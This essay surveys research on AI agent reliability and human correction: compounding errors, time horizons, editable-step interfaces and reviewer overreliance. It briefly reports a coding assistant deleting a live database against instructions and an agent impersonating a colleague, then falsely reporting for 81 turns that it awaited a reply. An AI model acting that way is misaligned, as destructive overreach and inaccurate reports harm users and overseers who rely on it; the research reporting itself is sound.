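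Whether an agent changing the database needs near-perfect accuracy depends on what the company prepares in advance. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, so an instruction is not much of a safeguard. A recent backup makes most of the damage reversible, and a trial on a copy lets a person see what the change does before it reaches real customers.

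Being able to reverse an error helps only if somebody notices it. A company can correct a wrong price in its database at any time, but customers will keep paying that price until somebody spots the mistake.

### How errors build up over steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail often on a long task. If every step has to be right, and each has the same chance p of being right regardless of the others, the chance of completing n steps is:

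success = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

A person who catches and fixes four out of five errors as they occur cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2%. A 50-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time (0.998^50).

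| Steps | 99% per step | 99%, four in five errors fixed | 99.9% per step | 99.9%, four in five errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 82% | 96% |

With this reviewer, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right does about as well over 50 steps as an unreviewed agent that gets 99.98% right. For this to work, the reviewer has to check each of the 50 steps before the agent builds on it.

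The formula applies only when the whole chain has to be right. With an error rate of 6.25% per row, fewer than one in 170 payment sheets of 80 rows would be flawless, but a typical sheet would still have 75 rows that are correct and ready to use. Correcting the sheet row by row works well because it is effectively 80 short tasks, and an error in one row doesn't affect the others.

### When one step affects the next

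Steps in a chain are seldom independent. When an agent can run the program it wrote, see it crash and fix the fault, the formula is too pessimistic. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to their mistakes, while an older model tended to repeat its own.

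An early mistake can also ruin the rest of a task. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

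The researchers had Anthropic's Claude trace the original error in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against it before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but they never fully removed the mistaken belief or decision behind the trouble.

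These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because every run in the sample failed. They also rest on Claude's reading of the runs, which nobody has systematically checked. In the runs where a human had also labeled the original error, though, Claude's choice was within one step of the label 59% of the time. Restarting the agent from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. A person with time for only one check should therefore probably look at the plan.

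### What a time horizon tells a deployer

The best-known measure of how agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model is expected to complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

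An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company can therefore learn a lot by running its own task several times. But METR runs each task only six times, and an agent that fails one time in ten would pass all six runs more than half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure.

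Time horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and they had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with any confidence. METR still publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't show whether performance is reliable.

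Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, and extrapolated estimates depend on the curve used. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Under this model, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or about 23 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. METR fits a different curve, which gives the same agent a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes if its 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon.

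Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that had completed the first half of a task would need less oversight in the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves can't support this conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the risk within each task stays constant or rises. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's older data, they are evidence against a falling risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an accelerating risk and advises companies to measure reliability per step on their own tasks. For now, companies have no good reason to check an agent's work less closely in the second half of a task.

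Real work is harder than the tests. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, whereas most work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. *Research acceleration* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring model training but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

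In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used company data to estimate 80% horizons on real work. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours on METR's tasks for a model from early 2026. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast.

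The horizon has a further weakness for irreversible actions because very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, which METR acknowledges and Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. An agent that deletes the wrong file and then recreates it can still pass a task, but on a live system the file might not be recoverable.

### The same task, five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested directly whether agents behave the same way twice. They took 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran each one five times on every task in two sets, one of general research and file handling, the other of airline customer service. For each task they calculated:

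consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even as accuracy rose. This seems to conflict with METR's data, in which repeated runs of the same task usually either all succeed or all fail. But the tasks are different, and the strict score makes an occasional lapse look large.

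A consistent agent can be consistently wrong. An agent that ignored every credit note would score 1 for consistency on those rows. Companies can deal with this fault more easily than with occasional errors, because a short trial exposes it and one added instruction may fix it. But an agent that misses one credit note in ten could pass the same trial.

Two other results matter for whether a person can step in at the right moment. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning, such as writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", changed the outcome for many models. The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on the research tasks it was no better a guide to which answers were correct. A company that sends a reviewer only the items its agent is unsure about would therefore miss many errors.

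In the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues still keep safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### The case for accuracy first

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argued in *It's time to be right* (April 2026) that defects will limit the use of agents more than a lack of ability will. Brooker groups agents by how often users encounter defects and how serious those defects are, and asks who would use each kind.

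| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | People for whom rough work is enough | Almost nobody |
| Rare | Everybody | Experts who can review and debug the work |

Rare but serious defects, in the bottom right corner of this table, are the hardest case for advocates of human correction. Only people who deeply understand the work can use the agent safely in this case, and Brooker observes that debugging software often takes far more understanding than building it did. Better editing tools don't give more people that understanding, but a lower defect rate helps all users, including those who would never have noticed the defect.

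Brooker gives a small example in which an agent took five attempts to draw a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails, and insisted after each failure that Brooker was wrong about the shape. Its first attempt was a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and anyone who didn't know the difference would probably have used it.

Greater accuracy also reduces both the repairs needed and the errors that remain, whoever does the reviewing. Brooker offers no data on how many people use each kind of agent, but the argument depends only on capable reviewers being scarce, which is plausible in medicine, law and the running of large computer systems.

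### A faultless agent can still be wrong

The reply builds on Wang, Yang and colleagues' argument that instructions are never complete. If the company tells its agent to pay the amount on each invoice, an agent that never makes a mistake will overlook the credit note on every run and still score perfectly for consistency. Greater accuracy only makes the agent follow the incomplete instruction more faithfully, so a person who knows what the payment is for has to supply the missing rule.

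Even professional test writers leave such gaps. An earlier audit of the 50 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues drew on had found errors in 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When the researchers used only the other 26, the models' measured accuracy rose significantly. Agents had been losing points for correct work on the faulty tasks.

How often flawed task descriptions cause failures depends on the work. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced only 4 of the 95 failures they examined to a defective description that the agent could not have seen through. But most of their tasks were questions with one correct answer, which leave little unsaid. Descriptions of office work have larger gaps. Naam, for instance, had to adjust the OpenAI estimate because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks.

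A really good agent could notice the gap and ask about it when the documents contradict each other, as the invoice and the credit note do. It would have no reason to ask if the files contained no sign of the problem, for example if a manager had agreed by phone to withhold payment until the supplier replaced a part. Brooker's remedies include having coding agents work from a written specification. This narrows the gap, but somebody still has to write the specification and notice what it lacks.

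The argument is strongest when the purpose of the work is hard to write down, and weakest when an instruction can be complete. "Send 6,250 euros to this account" leaves nothing to interpret, so requiring near-perfect accuracy is meaningful and reasonable. But the right amount depends on what the company has agreed with its supplier, and the accountant may not realize that the agent needed a rule about credit notes until they see the wrong figure in the sheet.

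## Building outputs that a person can correct piece by piece

An accountant who finds the overlooked credit note knows the right amount. The format of the agent's output affects how long the correction takes and what else changes with it. The accountant can change one cell if the payment sheet is a spreadsheet, but has to ask the agent for a new one if it is a PDF.

### What a local edit needs

Software must provide five things before a person can correct one part of an output and trust that the rest won't change.

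1. **Parts the person recognizes.** An accountant thinks in suppliers, invoices and amounts, so one row per payment works well. A block of program code that fills all 80 rows does not, even if the agent worked that way.
2. **A visible link from each part to the step that made it.** Someone who clicks on 7,450 should see which invoice it came from and the rule the agent applied, in this case "the amount due is the amount on the invoice".
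3. **A way to change one part without regenerating the others.** The software has to enforce this itself, because an agent may not obey a request to leave the other rows alone.
4. **A rule for what to recompute.** A new amount has to change the total but not the supplier's bank account. Spreadsheets manage this because every formula names the cells it depends on. An agent's steps need a similar record.
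5. **Undo.** People try out a correction more readily if they can go back.

Spreadsheets already let people correct individual cells, and an agent can often show where a number came from by writing a formula instead of the finished number. If a cell contains only "6250", an accountant can't tell how the amount was calculated. A formula that subtracts the credit note from the invoice shows the calculation and updates the result if someone corrects either figure.

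### One correction, made two ways

Suppose the agent made the payment sheet in four steps. It listed the invoices, matched each supplier to a bank account, set the amounts due and added them up. The sheet contains five errors, and the accountant has spent 160 minutes finding four of them.

The accountant could describe the four errors in a message and ask for a corrected sheet. The agent then fills in all 80 rows again from the documents. If it gets those four right but gets 6.25% of the other 76 wrong, the same rate as before, the new sheet contains almost five errors. The accountant spends another 160 minutes checking it, again catches 80% of the errors, and is left with about one, as before. This estimate is pessimistic, because the agent would probably reproduce many of the rows it got right the first time, but the accountant can't know whether it did without comparing the two sheets.

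With local edits, the accountant corrects four cells in about four minutes and doesn't need a second review. One error still remains.

The accountant can also correct the cause. Instead of typing 6,250 into the cell, they open the third step and add "less any credit note" to its rule. The software keeps the original sequence of steps and starts a second version from the edited step, known as a branch. In the new branch it recalculates the amounts and the total, but it does not repeat the first two steps. It then lists the rows that differ between the branches. Suppose there are three:

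- the row with the credit note the accountant had found
- a row with a credit note the accountant had missed
- a row that was right before and is now wrong, because the supplier had already deducted the credit from the invoice

The accountant checks these three rows in six minutes, keeps the first two changes and reverses the third. Correcting a rule can also remove unnoticed errors that have the same cause as the one somebody noticed. It can introduce new errors too, which is why the list of differences matters. But the list omits errors that are the same in both branches, such as a row that is wrong because the agent never opened a supplier's email containing a credit note.

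### A spreadsheet agent that stops at each step

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of editing with PISTA, an add-in for Microsoft Excel. Eight people first used a simpler prototype to calculate the cost of restocking a food warehouse. The prototype's agent paused after each step, described what it had done and highlighted the cells it had changed. The user could correct that one step, and the agent then updated the later ones.

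All eight participants found these corrections useful, but five were reluctant to make them. They couldn't predict how a change would spread, and one wanted to know what "exactly is going to change in next steps". The prototype also offered no way to reverse a step or compare two versions, so even a small correction felt risky. Four participants complained that the highlighting showed where values had changed but not how they were calculated. They could click a cell to see its formula, but couldn't do this for every cell in a large range.

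The researchers designed PISTA to address these complaints. Before the agent starts, PISTA lists the agent's planned actions and the decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. The user can edit this list. At each step, PISTA explains the change and shows the formula, the cells it reads from and the cells it writes to. An "Ask" button lets the user question the step, and an "Edit" button lets them correct it, with suggestions for people who don't know what to try. If a correction affects later calculations, PISTA opens a branch, regenerates the later steps there and keeps the original. The branches appear as a tree, and the user can click between them to compare results.

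Sixteen people then tried PISTA. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a version of the agent that lacked these features. That version changed the sheet directly and summarized what it had done. The researchers built the tasks from questions on Excel forums. One task involved looking up probabilities on another sheet to calculate weighted revenue, adding up the results by priority, and removing duplicates that differed only in capitalization. Each task had five requirements.

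| Average result | PISTA | Same agent without the features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

PISTA's users wrote prompts about half as long because they no longer had to restate the whole task. They also sent fewer prompts, averaging either 3.18 or 2.19 (the paper reports both figures), against 4.00 for the plain agent. Participants felt more in control with PISTA, and 12 of the 16 felt more strongly that the result was their own. They also explained the agent's work better, with more detail about its steps and formulas.

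PISTA reduced the effort of correcting the agent, but it did not clearly make the work more correct. With either version, the finished sheets failed almost half the requirements. The difference in detected problems is weak evidence of better checking, because Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for it and the count includes problems that the tool flagged. But the study was too small to rule out a benefit. Success rates varied so widely between sessions that a real improvement of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

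Several participants trusted PISTA's work more because they could inspect each step, and one said they therefore felt less need to check it thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues regard this trust as earned through participation. It would be justified if the sheets had been more accurate, but the success rates give little sign of that. A company takes a risk if its employees become more confident in work that is no more accurate.

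The study also can't show which feature helped, because the plain agent had none of them. Usage gives a hint, since 15 of the 16 participants used branching, typically three times, whereas only six used the display of formulas. People apparently valued being able to try something and go back.

### Editable steps and plans

An earlier study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. The researchers built two tools that let users see and edit the AI's assumptions, such as how it would clean a column of ratings. One tool worked through a task step by step. The other showed all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Eighteen people who regularly analyzed data in Python used both tools and an ordinary chat version. The researchers made the tasks hard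 enough that the AI, working alone, failed each one in all ten trial runs.

Participants felt more in control with the editable tools and found it easier to check and fix the AI's work, but they were no faster and no more successful. In 31 of 108 attempts, they announced that they had finished while an error remained. The experimenter then gave them a hint, which helps explain why all but seven attempts eventually succeeded. Without the hints, many of these errors would have remained in the finished work. Participants needed fewer hints with the editable tools (10 with the plan-first tool and 8 with the step-by-step tool, compared with 13 with the chat version), but the differences are small enough to be chance.

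*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an editable plan inside a document editor for researchers. The user can rewrite a step, take it over from the agent, or correct its result before the next step uses it, for example by deleting irrelevant papers from a search. In late 2024, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window running the same agent to work on open questions from their own projects. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly, and the median for usefulness was 3.5 with each tool.

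Cocoa changed how people spent their time. They spent 34% of the session reading the agent's results, compared with 54% in the chat, and 15% correcting results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% for the nearest equivalent in the chat. They edited 28 of the 86 steps and deleted about one in six of the items the agent found. This shows that people will correct an agent's intermediate work if they can do so directly. We can't tell from the study whether the final results improved, because it measured usefulness only through participants' own ratings.

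Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week and assigned more of the steps to themselves, especially writing, close reading and strategic decisions. They also treated good intermediate results as checkpoints. One had a list of papers they knew to be relevant, so they reworked only the step after the search.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a prototype from Microsoft, applies the same idea to web tasks. The agent writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps, and the user edits the list before accepting it. While the agent works, the user can pause it or take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. An editable plan helps only if people notice what is wrong with it, and a plausible plan can mislead them.

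The researchers first tested the system with simulated users, played by a language model, on 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations. Alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each question, the agent answered 51.9% correctly, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. Part of this gain came from the simulated user answering in the agent's place, which it did in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave no final answer. The simulated user also sometimes leaked the answer.

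The gain in correctness is still large, and it came from a user who knew something the agent did not. Participants in the PISTA study worked on unfamiliar spreadsheets, which may be one reason their corrections made little difference. An accountant who knows how the company treats credit notes is more like the simulated user who had notes.

### Tracked changes and code diffs

Writers can already accept or reject tracked changes individually. InkSync, an editor that Philippe Laban and colleagues presented in 2023, shows a language model's suggestions in this form. It also warns the writer when a suggestion introduces information that was not in the document, helps them search for confirmation, and keeps a record of the generated text so that someone else can audit it later. In two usability studies with the models of that time, people edited more accurately and efficiently with InkSync than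 with a chat window. The warning is probably important because it directs the writer to the changes most likely to contain an invented fact, which an "accept" button alone would not do.

Programmers use diffs, which list the lines that a change removes and adds. They can reject one block of lines and keep another, and version control stores the earlier states of the program. But diffs become hard to read as tasks grow. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reference solutions average 13 lines in SWE-bench Verified, 361 in SWE-Bench Pro and 730 in DeepSWE, spread over about seven files in DeepSWE. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that an agent's own change can be longer than the reference solution in SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer who rejects one block of a 730-line change also has to work out whether the other blocks depend on it.

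Sabouri and colleagues propose a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a change instead of every element it affects. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the reviewer sees the formula with an explanation, not 500 highlighted cells. For code, the reviewer would see the function or design decision that changed. This would save a lot of reading, but a correct formula can still give a wrong result in an unusual row. The rule "invoice less credit note" looks right, but it produced the wrong amount for the supplier who had already deducted the credit. A reviewer therefore needs both the formula and a list of rows where it might not apply, such as those with missing documents or unusually large changes.

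### When it is easier to say what is wrong

Editing by hand is not always the easiest way to make a correction. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of correcting food records that an AI system had generated from photographs of meals. In the first, people searched a database in the MyFitnessPal app and edited foods and portions themselves. In the second, they said or typed what was wrong, or chose from suggested corrections and pictures of portion sizes. The AI then regenerated the record, and they checked it before accepting. For example, if a user said that the milk was unsweetened almond milk, the system would keep the weight of 183 grams and update the calories and nutrients.

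Thirty people corrected five meals with each method. Stating the correction took 251 seconds in total, compared with 318 by hand, and required about half as many clicks. Participants rated its workload at 36 out of 100, compared with 55 for correcting by hand, and 27 of the 30 preferred stating the correction. It also produced calorie records closer to the reference values, with an average error of 72 kilocalories instead of 103. Errors for protein, carbohydrate and fat did not differ significantly between the methods.

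The comparison has several weaknesses. Everyone used the manual method first, so practice may have helped them with the second. The two methods used different food databases and software, which could explain the better calorie figures. Participants also received a card listing the foods and their preparation, so they only had to judge the portions. The study shows how to make a known correction with little effort, but it provides no evidence about finding errors.

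Regeneration beat editing by hand for meal records, but a meal record takes only a few seconds to check again, and its fields depend on each other, so changing the food by hand means changing several entries. The payment sheet takes hours to check again and its rows are mostly independent, so local edits may still suit it better. The two approaches can also be combined. The accountant could write "deduct the credit note" for one row, and the software could let the agent change only that row. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest direct editing when users know the exact value, and plain-language corrections when one change affects several fields.

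### Steps that are too small or too large

People get tired of an agent that stops after every operation, but if it does too much between stops, they can't check its steps. Participants in the first PISTA study complained about both problems. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step.

PISTA stops only when the agent changes data or a calculation, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups every other action with the step that action belongs to. In the payment example, deciding how to treat credit notes would be its own step, while opening a folder of invoices would be part of a larger one. Sabouri and colleagues found that this worked in practice, although they did not compare it with other ways of dividing the work.

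The right amount of planning also depends on the task. Cocoa's users liked to see a complete plan for a literature review, but when brainstorming, some wanted only the next step, because they couldn't know what should follow until they saw that step's result.

### Agents that change more than the user asked

Many participants in the PISTA study were reluctant to send the plain agent a correction because they feared it would redo everything and break the sheet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating a food record can alter details the user did not mean to change. They suggest highlighting the changed fields and letting people accept them individually.

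Neither study counted such unwanted changes, so a company should test for them itself. It could ask the agent for 20 corrections of one cell each and use ordinary software to compare the sheet before and after. Any change outside the chosen cell and the totals that depend on it is excessive editing. In daily use, the software can run the same comparison after every correction and hold back unexpected changes until the user approves them. The agent's summary can't replace this comparison, because the agent may leave out a change it made by mistake.

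### Edits that undo other edits

A change to an early step can make later ones wrong. The designs handle this differently, and most of them have drawn complaints.

| Design | What happens to later steps | What users ran into |
|---|---|---|
| PISTA | The agent regenerates them in a new branch and keeps the original | Most used the branches to compare and go back |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tools | The AI regenerates them and a separate tab keeps the old version | The new version dropped corrections they had made further down |
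| Cocoa | The agent replaces them if the edit changes the direction of the plan | Some wanted to keep the old steps and their results |
| Magentic-UI | The agent may write a new plan for the remaining work | Four of 12 wanted to change a finished step and continue from there |

Losing corrections is the most dangerous of these problems. Suppose the accountant corrects a supplier's bank account by hand and then changes the rule the agent uses to match suppliers to accounts. If the agent regenerates the whole column, it may restore the wrong account. The accountant has already fixed that row, so they have no reason to check it again and will probably miss the error.

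One participant in the data analysis study stopped making changes near the top because everything below would be lost. They would have preferred the tool to leave outdated parts in place and mark them. A payment system could do this and also treat each of the accountant's entries as fixed. If a new rule contradicts an entry, the software should show both values and let the accountant choose.

Magentic-UI's users had a related problem when they changed a plan that was already running. Some changes worked, but the agent ignored others. One participant said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". An interface that accepts an edit but doesn't apply it is worse than one that doesn't allow edits, because the user believes they have dealt with the problem.

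### Agents that mishandle the user's own changes

People also edit files directly while an agent is working on them. Tan and colleagues found changes by the user in 59% of the real programming sessions they analyzed. In August 2026 they published a test of how agents respond when such a change is wrong.

The experiment used 200 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For nearly all of them, a separate AI system wrote a small, plausible edit that conflicted with the correct solution. The edits averaged about seven lines. Tests confirmed that each edit did not solve the task and that the reference solution stopped working when combined with it. The agent began each task as usual. When it opened the relevant code, the software inserted the edit, up to three times in a run, with a message presenting it as the user's work. To complete the task, the agent had to notice the conflict and resolve it.

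Nine models attempted each task three times with the edits and three times without. On average, the edits lowered their success rate by 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. A model's success rate without the edits was a poor predictor of how much it would lose. MiniMax M2.7, for example, ranked third when working alone but eighth with the edits, as its success rate fell from 76.5% to 62.7%.

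When the researchers gave seven of the models small edits that fitted the task, the average success rate changed by just 0.1 points, but it fell by 7.2 points with the conflicting edits. The interruption itself therefore did not cause the problem. Announcing the edit did not reliably help. In a test of four models, three did slightly worse when a message accompanied the conflicting edit than when the software inserted it silently.

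The researchers also examined runs that failed on tasks the model had solved without interference. In 63% of them, the user's faulty code was still in effect at the end. In another 14%, the agent replaced it with code that was also wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 usually challenged the edit, and its failures came more often from a bad replacement, while the MiniMax models mostly left the edit in place.

Even the two strongest models struggled on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%, though these figures are imprecise because the sample is small. The test did not include the newest models of late 2026, which may do better.

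This test rewarded agents for overriding the user, because every conflicting edit was wrong by design. At work the user is often right, and an agent that reverses a correct change does more harm than one that keeps it, so a high score is not quite what an employer wants. Tan and colleagues recommend training agents neither to accept every edit nor to undo edits automatically.

The accountant could easily make such a mistake, for example by typing 6,520 euros instead of 6,250. An agent that accepts the figure will overpay the supplier by 270 euros, and one that silently restores 7,450 will overpay by 1,200. A well-designed agent would keep the accountant's figure, point out that the invoice less the credit note comes to 6,250, and ask which amount to pay before preparing the transfer.

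## Helping reviewers find the errors

The accountant can correct a payment only after noticing that it is wrong, and the example's 80% detection rate is optimistic, because people editing AI drafts have often left most of the serious errors in place. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. But a survey can't show how many mistakes those checks find.

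### Doctors editing messages to patients

In 2025 Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors answer 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI draft, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
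- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four.

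Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A clinic that assumes every edited draft has been checked for errors would therefore overestimate how safe its drafts are. The doctors' impressions were also a poor guide to safety, as 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

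The simulation was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) provides some evidence from real use. It used an AI system to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, and those they discarded averaged 0.69, so clinicians did tend to avoid the worse drafts. A few subtle faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were more common in the drafts they used. But the largest of these differences, 1.1 percentage points, is only one or two of the 132 drafts.

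### Novices editing audio descriptions

Audio description is narration that tells blind and low-vision viewers what a video shows. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, asked 30 people who had never written audio description to describe five videos of about two minutes each. Each person wrote one description from scratch and edited two rough AI drafts and two better ones. The rough drafts came from a minimal prompt, and the better ones came from a system that followed professional guidelines and took the rest of the video into account. On average, a description took 38 minutes from scratch, 31 with a rough draft and 14 with a better one.

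Participants deleted about 11 passages from each rough draft and one from each better draft. More than 80% of these passages repeated something nearby. Only 19 of the 664 deletions from rough drafts removed a false statement. Participants also added things the drafts had left out, mostly actions and facial expressions.

Participants left in some errors that were harder to see, including two in the better drafts. In a paper-folding video, they corrected a fold that went in the wrong direction, but only one of 13 changed "turn the paper 45 degrees", although the video showed a 90-degree turn. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft misplaced a circle drawn on a neuron, and only two of 15 people revised the sentence.

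Editing introduced errors too. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unnamed red sauce.

One omission suggests that a better draft can help people spot an obvious gap without helping them spot a subtle mistake. A cooking video displayed the instruction "1/2 tsp baking powder", but both AI drafts left it out. Of the people who wrote from scratch, 14 of 16 included it. Five of the eight with the better draft added it, but only one of the six with the rough draft did. The rough draft needed so many other corrections that people may have had little attention left for what was missing. This is one instruction in one video, so the exact proportions mean little.

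### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is that reviewers anchor on the draft. A participant in the audio description study added a missing action to a scene from the film *Tangled*, but kept calling the heroine "the woman", as the draft did, instead of Rapunzel. In the payment example, an accountant who sees 7,450 euros in the sheet will probably look for a document with that amount, and will find the invoice.

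Accepting an AI system's work when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones.

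Some errors are invisible to anyone who reads only the draft, however slowly. Outdated vaccination advice looks fine to a doctor who doesn't know that the guidance has changed, and the payment sheet doesn't show the credit note. To find these errors, the reviewer first has to realize that they need to consult something outside the draft.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. Their simulation can't confirm this, because it didn't vary the number of faulty drafts, and four in 18 is not especially rare. There is stronger evidence from visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewing works the same way, the detection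 rate will fall as agents improve, and a company that measured the rate on an older agent will overestimate it for a newer one.

### Plans that look right

Fluent writing may also hide errors, because readers take confident, orderly text as a sign of careful work. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says none of the studies it reviewed tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from plans.

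*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent that planned and then carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's steps as it worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither. The agent's plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

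The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well people's trust matched the quality of the plan. Group averages were between 0.75 and 0.97 for sound plans but between 0.03 and 0.27 for flawed ones, because people trusted nearly all the plans. Being able to edit the plan did not help them judge it. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

In one of the flawed plans, a single step contained two actions, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who couldn't edit the plan completed this task, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing also made the sound plans slightly worse, lowering their quality score from 5 out of 5 to an average of between 4.3 and 4.8.

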